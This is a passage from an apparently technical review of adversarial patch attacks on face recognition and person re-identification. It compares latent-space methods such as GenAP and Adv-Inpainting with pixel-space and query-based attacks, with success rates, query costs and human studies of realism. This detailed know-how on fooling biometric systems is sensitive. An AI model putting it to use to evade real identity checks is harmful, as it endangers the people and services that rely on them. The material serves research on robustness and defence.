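Face-related content is not enough either. In the supplement, Xiao and colleagues test SemanticAdv, an earlier method that slightly changes facial attributes by blending a generator's internal states. Confined to the eyeglass region, it fooled ArcFace in 82% of 100 pairs, CosFace in 19% and FaceNet in 11%. GenAP fooled them in 100%, 51% and 36% of the same pairs. The comparison favored SemanticAdv, because they counted a pair as a success if any of the attribute edits worked. They attribute SemanticAdv's weakness to the small changes it allows, which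 limit its capacity.

All these ablations concern impersonation. The content of the training photographs could matter less for dodging, where the patch need not resemble anyone. Kaznacheev and colleagues' grey blotches, made without a face model, usually achieved dodging.

### Four latent spaces in one generator

StyleGAN has several places to adjust the input, and the choice affects the result almost as much as the training data does. A small mapping network turns a random code z, from the space Z, into a style code w, from the space W. Both codes hold 512 numbers. The part of the network that draws the image takes w as an input at every layer. A generator that draws images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 of these inputs (*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, 2021), and normally all 18 receive the same w.

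In the extended space W+, each of the 18 inputs can have its own style code, which gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. The network also adds grids of random values, called noise maps, that supply fine detail. According to *Image2StyleGAN++* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019), StyleGAN has 18 of these maps, two at each resolution from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024. Together they contain about 2.8 million numbers.

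Xiao and colleagues searched each space in a face-trained StyleGAN2, again for impersonation with ArcFace as the surrogate. The counts below are for a generator of 1,024-pixel pictures:

| Space | Numbers to set | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | 41.75% | 11.25% | 8.00% |
| W | 512 | 95.75% | 47.75% | 38.25% |
| W+ | 9,216 | 100.00% | 57.50% | 46.25% |
| Noise maps | about 2.8 million | 20.75% | 5.00% | 4.50% |
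| W+ and noise maps | about 2.8 million | 100.00% | 58.25% | 46.25% |

The number of unknowns does not predict the success rate. Z and W both have 512 dimensions, but searching W instead of Z more than doubled the success rate on the surrogate and quadrupled transfer to CosFace. The noise maps have by far the most unknowns and did worst. Adding them to W+ changed the result on CosFace by three pairs out of 400.

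The noise result is easy to understand because, with the style codes fixed, the noise maps mostly rearrange fine detail on a face whose features are already settled. The Z result is harder to explain, because every face that Z can produce is also available in W. Either the search in Z gets stuck, or the patches that fool ArcFace come from style codes that the mapping network never produces but that a search can reach by adjusting w directly.

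The ablation of network designs also changes the latent space being searched. ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, fooled ArcFace in 67.5% of pairs and transferred to CosFace in 23.75%, while the original StyleGAN reached 100% and 55%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN's style-based design might be important, but they searched StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 in W+ with the noise maps, while ProGAN has only one latent space. StyleGAN2 did worse than ProGAN against both face recognition models when searched in Z. The style-based design helps by making W and W+ available, but the ablation gives no evidence that it helps in any other way.

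### Is the search low-dimensional?

Xiao and colleagues describe GenAP as optimisation on a "low-dimensional manifold", meaning a thin surface of face-like pictures inside the much larger space of all pictures. The phrase is wrong as a description of the number of unknowns in their main experiments. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 112-by-112-pixel face crop contain about 2,400 colour values, while W+ has nearly four times as many numbers. Adding the noise maps brings the search to about 74 times the number of colour values in the whole crop.

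A latent code can have more coordinates than there are directions in which the picture can noticeably change. In *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) measured how far the style code moves when the random code moves slightly in each of 512 independent directions. In the direction ranked 150th, the style code moved only about 0.5% as far as in the strongest direction. They discard up to 90% of the directions as negligible, which would leave as few as about 50.

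So the style codes that the mapping network produces lie near a thin surface, and a search in Z cannot leave it. That search fooled the surrogate in fewer than half of the pairs, so the space that best fits the phrase "low-dimensional" had too little usable capacity. The searches that worked adjusted W or W+ directly, where GenAP's objective does not keep the code near the surface.

The W+ space of a StyleGAN trained only on faces can represent much more than faces. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched this space for codes that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, paintings and cars. They obtained reasonable copies of all five kinds, with the best results on faces. When they erased a nose from a photograph, the copy lacked a nose too, so a code in W+ does not always produce a complete face.

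A latent-space search can in principle reach only some of the patches open to a pixel-space search, but this limit matters very little in the space GenAP used for its main experiments, because that space includes the noise maps. In *Image2StyleGAN++*, Abdal and colleagues report that any image can be reproduced by using the noise maps along with W+. Copies made through W+ alone had a typical error of roughly a tenth of the brightness range, and adjusting the noise maps afterwards reduced it to about 1% or less.

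### What does the regularising

If the search could reach almost any patch, the most plausible reason it settled on patches that transfer is the path it takes. It starts at a face, and each adjustment of the latent code changes whole features together, so it tends to find a solution made of facial features before it reaches less face-like patches.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Both start at a brightness of 0.5. The surrogate responds to brightening them with +3 and −1, and the target with +3 and +1. Let a generator set the pixels to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. It can draw every possible pair, but a change in u moves both pixels together and has ten times the effect of a change in v. One step of equal size in each kind of search gives:

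| Search | Pixels after one step | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel space | 0.800, 0.400 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Latent space | 0.704, 0.696 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The pixel-space step exploits the surrogate's negative response to the second pixel, which the target does not share. The latent-space step keeps the two pixels almost equal. It gains less than half as much as the pixel-space step on the surrogate, but slightly more on the target. With enough steps, the latent search could still make the pixels differ, so its advantage comes from reaching other solutions first.

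Some evidence about real generators fits this account. In Abdal and colleagues' first paper, the codes for faces lay about 31 from the code of the average face, compared with about 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. A search that starts among the faces therefore has to move a long way to produce anything else. This also explains why the training data mattered so much in GenAP, since a search in a car-trained generator starts among cars and changes car features.

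Nobody tested this account against GenAP directly, for instance by measuring how far its finished codes were from ordinary ones. Other researchers add explicit terms to keep a search near familiar codes, as Claudel and colleagues do in a diffusion model's latent space. For StyleGAN, *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) introduces a penalty that pulls codes towards the region where the training data's codes are densest.

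Broader research on adversarial examples gives a reason to expect face-like patches to transfer between models. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface on which natural data lie, and that resisting those that stay on it is essentially the same as generalising well. An adversarial example on the surface is therefore a plausible image that a model gets wrong through an ordinary mistake, and other models trained on similar faces are likely to make the same one.

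The same literature suggests that confining the search to the surface should make an attack much weaker. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), this constraint reduced the attack's effectiveness by over 90% against a classifier trained on 66 million synthetic examples. GenAP showed no such loss against ArcFace, which it fooled in every pair.

One difference is that the synthetic study allowed only limited changes to a picture and trained its classifier on far more data than usual. Another is that GenAP's finished picture is not a natural face. The generator draws a plausible face, but the attack pastes a strip of it onto someone else's, combining features that never occur together. The patch may therefore be on the surface even though the attacked photograph is not.

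### A face model with 224 numbers

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested the low-dimensional idea with a method that does have few unknowns. It designed patches as three-dimensional surfaces and compared two searches. One adjusts the position and colour of the points on the surface, and a face has thousands of them. The other adjusts the 224 coefficients of a 3D morphable model, a statistical model that describes any face as an average face plus a weighted sum of stored variations. The model uses 80 coefficients for facial shape, 64 for expression and 80 for texture.

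The coefficients did better on nearly every test. For impersonation patches around the eyes, made on ArcFace for 400 CelebA-HQ pairs, transfer to CosFace rose from 37.75% to 59%, and transfer to a ResNet-50 model rose from 33.25% to 66.25%. Success on ArcFace itself rose from 63.25% to 96.5%.

That last gain arose because the search over thousands of points was failing to find good solutions at all. Overfitting to ArcFace cannot explain it, because an overfitted patch does well on the model it was made on. Kaznacheev and colleagues saw a similar failure in their blob search, where removing the restarts that let it escape dead ends cut success on ArcFace from 80.7% to 58%. A smaller or better-organised search space can therefore both make good patches easier to find and favour patches that transfer.

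Yang and colleagues also added penalties to the point-by-point search to make the surface smoother, but these changed the rates for these eye patches by no more than about one percentage point. Smoothness therefore does not explain what the coefficients contributed.

Searching over only 224 numbers did not prevent overfitting. Yang and colleagues ran the search on a ResNet-50 surrogate from two different starting faces, and both versions fooled the surrogate every time. Starting from the attacker's own coefficients gave success rates of 42.75% on ArcFace and 29.75% on CosFace, while starting from the target's coefficients, fitted to the attacker's pose, gave 86.25% and 61.25%. Xiao and colleagues had treated this kind of sensitivity to the starting point as a symptom of overfitting in pixel space, and it is larger in this search than in their pixel-space results.

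Searching the coefficients was also less effective than pixel-space search in some cases. For patches shaped like a respirator mask and tested on CosFace, a flat pixel-space patch with random transformations reached 29.25% to 36.25%, depending on the surrogate, while the coefficient search reached only 20.75% to 21.75%. For patches over the eyes and nose, pixel-space search did better on CosFace with two of the three surrogates. The advantage of a face model thus depends on the region the patch covers and on the target model.

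### Very small patches

Pixel-space search has its clearest advantage on very small patches when the attacker can see inside the model. The evidence comes from a supplementary experiment in which Xiao and colleagues tried to make ordinary image classifiers output one chosen wrong label by adding a square patch.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, they tried GenAP in two ways. In one, the generator drew pictures of the chosen class and the search adjusted only its Z code. In the other, the search adjusted W+ and the noise maps without fixing a class. The success rates on the surrogate, over 1,000 pictures, were:

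| Share of the picture covered | Pixel space | Z, chosen class fixed | W+ and noise, no class fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 53.0% | 46.2% | 12.8% |
| 14% | 79.3% | 83.4% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 86.5% | 96.9% | 33.3% |
| 56% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 46.1% |

A patch covering 6% of the picture has room for a pattern that exploits the classifier but hardly any for a recognisable frog or lorry. At 14% and above, the class-conditional generator did better even on the surrogate.

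The latent spaces rank in the reverse of their order on faces. Once the generator had the right class, Z did much better than W+ with noise, even though it has far fewer values to search over. The right content again mattered more than the size of the space. With the largest patches, a generated picture of the chosen class, pasted in without any search, succeeded in 74.5% to 80.8% of cases because it covered more than half of the original image.

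On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, pixel-space search fooled the surrogate more often than GenAP at every patch size. With 3% of the picture covered, pixel-space search succeeded in 50.1% of cases and GenAP in 2%. With 29% covered, the rates were 100% and 73.5%. But even at the largest size, the pixel-space patches fooled three other classifiers in at most 1.2% of cases, while GenAP's fooled them in 6.6% to 25.1%.

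## Are latent-space patches more realistic, and does realism weaken them?

GenAP's patches resemble parts of a face, but Xiao and colleagues built the method to make patches transfer, not to hide them. Their supplement even treats visibility as an advantage, since a patch that need not go unnoticed can make larger changes. They report no measure of how their patches look, so GenAP's better transfer says nothing about whether a generative model also makes patches more realistic. Writers on the subject use that word in three senses:

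- Natural texture means that the patch on its own looks like a picture of something real, such as an eyebrow or a tortoiseshell frame.
- Fit means that the patch matches the skin, pose and lighting of the face around it and shows no border.
- Passing unnoticed means that people who see the wearer find nothing odd.

A generator trained on portraits directly helps only with a patch's texture, and a patch with natural texture can still look out of place. For example, a strip of eyes cut from a portrait looks wrong on someone else's face. Thick black glasses do not match the surrounding skin at all, but they go unnoticed because people wear such glasses.

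Wang and colleagues credit generative models with natural-looking patches, but for six of the eleven attacks their survey labels latent, including GenAP and Face3DAdv, its table lists no technique for making the attack hard to notice. The table probably understates some of these attacks, since it also lists no such technique for Sharif and colleagues' adversarial generative nets, which use a discriminator to keep the frames looking real, but the blank entry for GenAP is accurate.

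### What the measures capture

Most papers put a number on realism by comparing the patched photograph with the original. The simplest such number is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose that a strip of skin consists of four pixels with a brightness of 0.6, and that three imaginary patches replace them:

| Patch | Pixels | MSE |
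|---|---|---|
| Slightly lighter skin | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Speckle | 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Dark spectacle frame | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 |

The lighter skin and the speckle have the same error, but the speckle doesn't look like skin. The frame has 25 times as much error as either, yet it looks ordinary.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two pictures using the responses of a neural network trained to classify photographs, instead of the pixels themselves. It adds up the differences between the responses at each location. "Patch" here means any small region of a picture. Because such networks respond to texture, speckle should score worse than a slight lightening. But LPIPS still measures distance from the bare face, so a real pair of glasses would also worsen the score. The same is true of structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness,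 contrast and structure. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026), a study of face patches made with a diffusion model, uses both measures.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures instead of two single pictures. A network reduces every picture to a list of features, and FID measures how far the two collections differ in the average and spread of those features. For a single feature, the formula is:

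FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Here μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation in each collection. Suppose two people have eyebrows with a darkness of 0 and 2, and patches swap their eyebrows. The collection still contains one 0 and one 2, so the average and standard deviation both stay at 1 and the FID is 0. LPIPS would register the wrong eyebrows in both pictures. FID is therefore closer to a measure of natural texture, while LPIPS combines poor fit with the amount of change.

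None of these numbers comes from human observers, and the studies that do use people ask them different questions. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) criticises the field for judging naturalness case by case, which it says leads to errors and inconsistencies. It proposes a shared set of human ratings and eye-movement records, but for driving scenes, not faces.

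In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), "human evaluation" means testing recognition models on 20 people who wore face patterns, not asking people how the patterns looked. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) comes closer to the kind of study patches need, although it concerns changes to photographs that disrupt face-swapping software. Participants saw each picture for two seconds and rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. A quarter of the pictures were unaltered originals, which matter because people find faults in ordinary photographs too.

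### Matching the patch to the face around it

The most detailed criticism of how GenAP's patches look comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting*. They call the patches conspicuous because GenAP ignores the surrounding image. Each patch keeps the skin tone, pose and lighting of the synthetic face it came from, and nothing in the objective corrects a mismatch, so a patch with natural texture can still fit badly.

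Their own method, Adv-Inpainting, treats the patch as a hole in the wearer's photograph and trains networks to fill it. One network encodes the photograph's pose, expression and style as codes in StyleGAN's W+ space. A face recognition model extracts identifying features from the target's photograph. A modified StyleGAN then generates the patch from both. At each point in the hole, an attention map sets how much the image follows the wearer's style alone and how much it follows a blend of wearer and target.

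Training penalises departures from the wearer's photograph more heavily near the edge of the hole than in the middle, so the interior can change more to serve the attack. Another network then retouches the result. Its training penalises jumps in brightness across the border and uses a discriminator that detects small regions that seem artificial. After training, the networks fill a new hole in a single pass, so Adv-Inpainting belongs with the methods that train a generator, not with GenAP.

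Li and colleagues compared appearance and impersonation success on several photograph datasets. These results are for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Lower FID and LPIPS scores mean a smaller difference from the original photographs. TIDIM is the pixel-space search with random transformations, and MobileFace is a compact recognition model for phones.

| Method | FID | LPIPS | ArcFace (surrogate) | CosFace | MobileFace | FaceNet |
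|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-space eyeglass frames (2016) | 104.37 | 88.47 | 45.43% | 2.41% | 5.67% | 9.10% |
| TIDIM | 136.30 | 87.86 | 88.34% | 27.86% | 21.77% | 22.53% |
| GenAP | 99.45 | 91.34 | 82.45% | 21.34% | 24.40% | 25.82% |
| Adv-Inpainting without attention | 74.34 | 66.45 | 83.67% | 29.46% | 24.15% | 36.17% |
| Adv-Inpainting without retouching | 86.56 | 73.49 | 84.56% | 34.45% | 33.05% | 38.20% |
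| Adv-Inpainting | 70.54 | 57.89 | 93.40% | 37.10% | 38.36% | 42.30% |

GenAP has a much better FID than TIDIM but a slightly worse LPIPS, and the older eyeglass frames also do better than GenAP on LPIPS. The pattern is the same on LFW. On FFHQ, a collection of high-quality portraits, GenAP is far ahead of TIDIM on FID and almost level on LPIPS. This is what one would expect of patches that look like faces but not like the face they are on. By these numbers, a latent-space patch has more natural texture than a pixel-space patch but changes the photograph at least as much.

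Adv-Inpainting does best on every measure, including MSE. Part of its lead on LPIPS and MSE comes from its training, which directly minimises LPIPS and squared pixel differences. FID is a fairer comparison because the training does not minimise it, although the discriminators have a similar effect. LPIPS usually lies between 0 and about 1, and Li and colleagues do not explain their scale, so their LPIPS values can only be compared within the table.

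The Adv-Inpainting paper reports no test with human observers. Its case for stealth rests on the belief that natural images attract less attention, and it acknowledges that some artefacts remain in the patches. The method also matches each patch to the pose, expression and lighting in a single photograph, all of which can change when someone wears the patch.

### Did the better fit cost anything?

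Within Adv-Inpainting, realism and transfer improved together. Adding the retouching network lowered FID from 86.56 to 70.54, raised transfer to all three unseen models by about three to five points, and raised success on ArcFace itself by nearly nine points. The attention map also improved appearance and transfer, but it helped transfer more and appearance less than the retouching network did.

Li and colleagues found that the penalty on squared pixel differences in the training objective reduced transfer, and they suggest that it leaves the attack too few patches to choose from. The LPIPS term improved appearance with almost no loss of transfer, and the penalty on jumps across the border improved both. Requiring every pixel to stay near its original value thus seems to weaken an attack more than requiring the picture to look right.

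Adv-Inpainting outperformed every rival method in 17 of 18 transfer comparisons. These used ArcFace or CosFace as the surrogate, with three photograph collections and three unseen models for each. The exception was transfer from CosFace to MobileFace on FFHQ, where Adv-Inpainting reached 27.26% and SMAP, a pixel-space method, reached 32.56%. Realism may not be the reason for Adv-Inpainting's success, because it also receives the target's identity features as an input, whereas GenAP starts from a random face. In Xiao and colleagues' pixel-space tests, starting from the target's features improved transfer without making the patches more realistic.

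The comparison with GenAP also needs caution, because Li and colleagues may have run a weaker version of it. GenAP beat TIDIM in only seven of the same 18 comparisons, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured a clear advantage for GenAP with the same two surrogates. On ArcFace itself, GenAP fooled the model in 82.45% of cases in Li and colleagues' tests and in every case in the original paper.

Some of the published GenAP figures look like copying errors. Its success rates against CosFace and MobileFace are exactly ten points higher on FFHQ than on LFW. Its success rate against ArcFace on LFW is 75.65, the same number as its MSE there, and its rates against FaceNet on both datasets are identical to those of the 2016 eyeglass frames. So the results for Adv-Inpainting are better evidence that a well-fitting patch can transfer than that GenAP transfers badly.

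### What people said about eyeglass frames

The 2019 version of *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* reports an online study of whether people could tell adversarial eyeglass frames from real ones. It had 301 participants in the United States, aged 18 to 73. The researchers told them that the study was for developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each person saw 30 pairs of eyeglasses in random order, 15 with real designs and 15 from attacks, and marked each pair as real or algorithm-made. All the pairs had the same shape and differed only in colouring.

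| Frames | Share marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Trained generator, all attacks | 47% |
| Trained generator, digital attacks | 49% |
| Pixel space, digital attacks | 31% |
| Pixel space with limited colour changes, digital attacks | 30% |
| Trained generator, frames for wearing | 45% |
| Pixel space, frames for wearing | 34% |

The real designs got only 61% because the pictures were flat patterns, not photographs of glasses, and because the participants knew that some were artificial. That makes 61% the fair baseline for the attack frames. Frames from the trained generator were 14 points below it and pixel-space frames about 30. All these differences are too large to be due to chance. Sharif and colleagues express them as odds ratios, and they interpret the ratio of 1.71 between real and generated frames to mean that real frames were 1.71 times as likely to pass. This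 overstates the gap, since 61% is only 1.3 times 47%.

The digital pixel-space frames were at a disadvantage on realism because the researchers left out the method's smoothness and printability penalties to give it the best chance of fooling the models. The comparison between the frames for wearing is fairer, because those pixel-space frames came from the original 2016 method, which has both penalties. People marked 45% of the latent-space frames for wearing as real, against 34% of the pixel-space ones, so the penalties seem to have done little to make the texture look natural.

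Realism varied widely around these averages. People marked the most convincing 26% of the generator's digital frames as real more than 60% of the time, a level that only the best half of the real designs reached. Among the frames made for wearing, 14% reached it. But the researchers chose those frames for their effect on the recognition models, so the most convincing frame need not be the most effective.

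The study tests how natural the texture looks and barely covers other kinds of realism. Participants did not see the frames on a face or as printed objects. They were also looking for fakes, as a guard at an airport gate might be but a passer-by would not. The attack also trains the generator, so the result is little evidence about attacks that search the latent code of a fixed generator.

### Harder attacks look worse

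The same study found a tradeoff between realism and effectiveness. When a frame also had to fool a second network that detects attacks, the share that people marked as real fell from 49% to 43%. People marked frames as real 52% of the time if they were made to let one person dodge recognition, compared with 38% if they were meant to work for many people. As the number of wearers grew during training, the generator began to draw patterns unlike any real eyeglasses, so the researchers trained separate generators for groups of similar people. They also kept training short because longer runs produced frames that stood out.

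Despite this competition, the more realistic frames were about as effective as the pixel-space ones. In digital tests, the trained generator and unlimited pixel-space search both succeeded at every dodging attempt. For impersonation, both reached 100% on the two small networks. On the two larger ones, the generator reached 88% and 90%, compared with 98% and 88% for pixel-space search. In tests where people wore the frames, the generator's did better than the pixel-space ones. When the attacker had full access to the model, realism therefore lowered the success rate by about ten points on one network and caused no measurable loss elsewhere.

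Sharif and colleagues tested whether digital dodging frames transfer between face recognition architectures. Frames made on two networks of a large architecture, VGG, also worked on networks of a compact one, OpenFace, in 63% and 88% of attempts, while frames made on OpenFace worked on VGG in 10% and 12%. They did not run the same test on pixel-space frames, so these rates do not show whether realism helped or hurt transfer.

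An attack can look natural without staying close to the original image, as *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) found with traffic signs. Its attack imitates natural damage to the signs, with an adjustable strength. Stronger damage increased the attack's success and lowered SSIM with the clean sign. Yet 32 people who rated the images without knowing which method had made them found the damaged signs almost as natural as real ones. A worn sign differs from a new one but is still an ordinary sight, as glasses are on a face.

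An attack can also adjust a generator's inputs without much loss of natural texture. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), online workers judged 74.3% of adversarial StyleGAN pictures to be real when the attack had changed the generator's noise inputs, and 70.8% when it had changed the style inputs. Both figures are less than four points below those for unaltered StyleGAN pictures. The images were whole scenes with no border between patch and skin, so the study did not test how well a patch blends into a face. GenAP was least effective when it searched the noise inputs, which had preserved realism better in this study.

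### A natural-looking patch that stopped transferring

In tests by Claudel and colleagues, a constraint meant to keep the patch natural weakened it much more. They tested person re-identification, which uses a picture of somebody from one camera to find the same person in pictures from others. The models work mostly from the whole body, so clothing and build matter as well as the face.

The measure is mean average precision, and a lower figure means a more successful attack. The system ranks all the stored pictures by similarity to the query. At each correct picture, precision is the share of results up to and including that position that are correct, and average precision is the mean of these values. If a person has two other pictures in the store and they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 75%. If a patch pushes them to positions 50 and 100, the precisions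 are 1/50 and 2/100, and the average is 2%. The final figure is the mean over all queries.

Claudel and colleagues trained their patch generators against OSNet, a small re-identification network, and tested the patches on a ResNet-50 that was not used in training the generators. Both recognition models were trained on Market-1501, which contains 32,668 images of 1,501 pedestrians from six cameras. The basic generator produced the unconstrained patches, and a variant that works through a frozen diffusion model produced the diffusion-constrained ones.

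| Patch | OSNet (white-box) | ResNet-50 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random | 75% | 68% |
| Unconstrained | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Diffusion-constrained | 5% | 43% |

With full access to the model, the constraint hardly mattered. On the unfamiliar model, the constrained patch lowered precision by 29 points, four of which a random patch would have achieved, whereas the unconstrained patch left the system with almost no correct results. The system also still placed a correct picture among its first ten results for 87% of queries with the constrained patch. (The table in the paper gives this figure for first place and 61% for the top ten, which cannot be right, so the labels are probably swapped.)

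The unconstrained patch is strong partly because it is large. When the researchers made it three times smaller, precision recovered from 0.3% to as much as 60%. They give no matching figures for smaller diffusion-constrained patches. Their impersonation results on faces also do not separate the two kinds of patch, so the constraint's effect on attack strength in face recognition is unknown.

It is also unclear how much the constraint improved realism. Claudel and colleagues describe the texture of the unconstrained patch as aggressive, and they expected it to stay conspicuous even with a smoothness penalty. They infer that the constrained patch looks natural from the diffusion model being frozen, but they report no FID, LPIPS or human ratings. A natural-looking patch on clothes could pass for a printed design, which is easier than disguising a patch on a face. But their tests put the patch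 at random positions in the image, where it may not line up with the clothes.

### Why the constraint helped GenAP and hurt here

GenAP's constraint improved transfer, but the constraint in Claudel and colleagues' experiment removed most of it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because "latent space" can refer to different kinds of constraint and the experiments differ in several other ways.

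Claudel and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to a loss of expressiveness, since a natural-looking patch has less room for adversarial features. A less expressive patch should also have struggled on OSNet, yet this one cut precision there from 90% to 5%. Their explanation could still hold, because precision cannot fall below zero. In the white-box test, a patch that only just defeats OSNet may therefore score about the same as a much stronger one, but the weaker patch would be more likely to fail on a model that responds a little differently.

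The generative model's training data may matter more. GenAP's generator was trained only on faces, so its patches consisted of features that face recognition models share. A general diffusion model is trained on pictures of every kind, so it keeps a patch looking like a real picture but does not steer it towards features that two re-identification models would treat alike. GenAP transferred poorly when its generator was trained on cars, while Adv-Inpainting, whose generator was trained on faces, transferred well. If this explanation is right, task-relevant content improves transfer, and natural texture alone does not.

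The unconstrained patches also differed in how well they transferred. Xiao and colleagues' pixel-space patches had overfitted to their surrogate, so a constraint could improve their transfer. Claudel and colleagues' unconstrained patch was already as effective on ResNet-50 as on OSNet, so any restriction could only weaken it. It probably transferred easily for two reasons. The generator had trained on many people with the patch in random positions, which discourages patterns that work in only one situation. The surrogate and the target had also trained on the same photographs with the same objective, so they probably shared more weaknesses than ArcFace and FaceNet do.

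The tasks and searches also differ. A pedestrian's clothes fill most of the picture, and a patch that covers them both removes and adds evidence. GenAP optimises a code for each pair of faces, while Claudel and colleagues train one network for all wearers and penalise large changes to the latent code. That penalty may have weakened the patch as much as the diffusion model did.

No published experiment appears to separate these explanations. Such an experiment would keep the recognition models, patch region and search the same and change only the generative model's training images. Xiao and colleagues came close when they compared face and car training images, but they did not test a general image model or measure how the patches looked. For re-identification, the missing comparison is between a general diffusion model and one trained on images of pedestrians.

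## How much does each kind of search cost?

A generative model adds a second network that somebody has to train and the attacker has to run. In exchange, it may reduce the number of attempts that a search needs. The cost of a patch has four parts:

- Queries are the images that the attacker submits to the target model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, point out that an attack with few queries is cheaper to repeat and can slip past defences that look for long runs of similar images.
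- Computation is the work that the attacker's own machine does for each patch.
- Training is the work of preparing a generator before it produces its first patch.
- Access is what the target returns, which may be an embedding, a similarity score or only a yes or no.

Rate limits affect how long a search takes. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a commercial service that accepts 20 requests a minute on its free tier and, by default, 10 a second on its paid tier. A search of 3,000 queries would take two and a half hours on the free tier and five minutes on the paid one.

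Few studies count queries. Of the 40 attacks in their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues cite only three for this measure, and they label all three as pixel-space attacks.

### What a transfer attack gives up

A transfer attack needs no queries but usually succeeds less often. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, measured the difference for impersonation in identification. The patched face had to match one chosen person more closely than anybody else in a database of 5,752 people. Four of the methods they compared use queries in different ways:

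- GenAP, the latent-space method of Xiao and colleagues, uses none.
- ZO-AdaMM searches pixel space through queries alone, without a surrogate.
- RHDE, from Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, does not design a pattern. It takes an ordinary sticker and uses the target's scores to find a position and an angle at which the sticker causes a mistake.
- The joint search, which is the 2022 paper's own method, runs pixel-space search on three surrogates. Its queries choose where the patch goes, how much weight each surrogate gets and how large a step the pixel search takes.

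These are the impersonation rates, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Method | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP | 28.75% (0) | 27.50% (0) | 24.25% (0) |
| ZO-AdaMM | 50.52% (2,874) | 40.41% (3,198) | 39.16% (3,106) |
| RHDE | 41.63% (522) | 29.40% (586) | 35.64% (577) |
| Joint search | 72.83% (27) | 49.50% (36) | 40.08% (77) |

GenAP succeeded about a quarter of the time with no queries, and the joint search succeeded 1.7 to 2.5 times as often with a few dozen. The joint search also takes a lot of computation. Each query tests a patch that took 150 rounds of pixel-space search on the surrogates, so 27 queries require about 4,000 rounds.

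A transfer attack sacrifices less success when the goal is dodging. GenAP dodged ArcFace in 57% of cases and CosFace in 56.5%, while ZO-AdaMM reached only 41.58% and 43.47% after more than 2,000 queries. The joint search again did best, at 72.09% and 62.5%.

### Why searching by queries is expensive

Without a surrogate, an attacker has to find by trial and error which way to change each unknown. Suppose that the similarity to the target person is 0.40 when one colour value is 0.51, and 0.38 when it is 0.49. The slope is (0.40 − 0.38) / 0.02 = 1, so raising the value increases the similarity. This takes two queries for one colour value.

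Measuring every slope once takes two queries per value, so a patch with about 3,800 colour values needs about 7,600 queries per step, and the search takes many steps. A StyleGAN code of 512 numbers needs 1,024 queries per step, and a code in the extended space W+ needs 18,432. Latent-space search therefore saves queries per step only if the code has fewer numbers than the patch has colour values. ZO-AdaMM limits its total by estimating slopes for only some of the pixels at each step.

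RHDE needs far fewer queries because it chooses only a sticker's position and angle. Wei, Guo and Yu first tried a sticker at every permitted position on 2,000 face photographs. On more than 96% of the faces that the sticker could disguise, the successful positions formed one or more clusters, so RHDE looks for new positions near good ones.

An exhaustive search tested every sticker position at 30 angles to find the highest success rate that any search could reach. For dodging on FaceNet, it succeeded on 79.52% of faces with an average of 11,640 queries, while RHDE succeeded on 76.26% with an average of 478. More queries could therefore have raised RHDE's success rate by only about 3 percentage points, because the sticker itself limits how many faces can be attacked. A fixed sticker has limited capacity, in the sense that Xiao and colleagues use the term for generators.

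The search can be similarly efficient when the target returns only a yes or no. DevoPatch, by Chen and colleagues, covers the wearer's face with a rectangle from a photograph of someone else, then moves and shrinks the rectangle as long as the model keeps making the desired mistake. Four integers describe the rectangle. On 400 pairs of faces for dodging and 400 for impersonation, DevoPatch succeeded every time against ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with averages of 960 to 1,129 queries.

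The perfect success rate follows largely from the design. The first rectangle covers much of the picture, so for impersonation the model's input is mostly the target's own photograph. The search uses its queries to shrink the rectangle. Against ArcFace, the final rectangle covered about 12% of the picture on LFW and 7.5% on CelebA. An earlier method that drew on the same target photographs succeeded in 52.5% of the ArcFace impersonations on LFW and used about 27,000 queries.

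DevoPatch uses no generative model and does not optimise colours. It benefits from starting with real features of the target, as do the pixel-space searches that Xiao and colleagues started from the target's photograph. A method that blends the target's face into its starting point has the same advantage, whatever space it searches.

### A diffusion model and a few dozen queries

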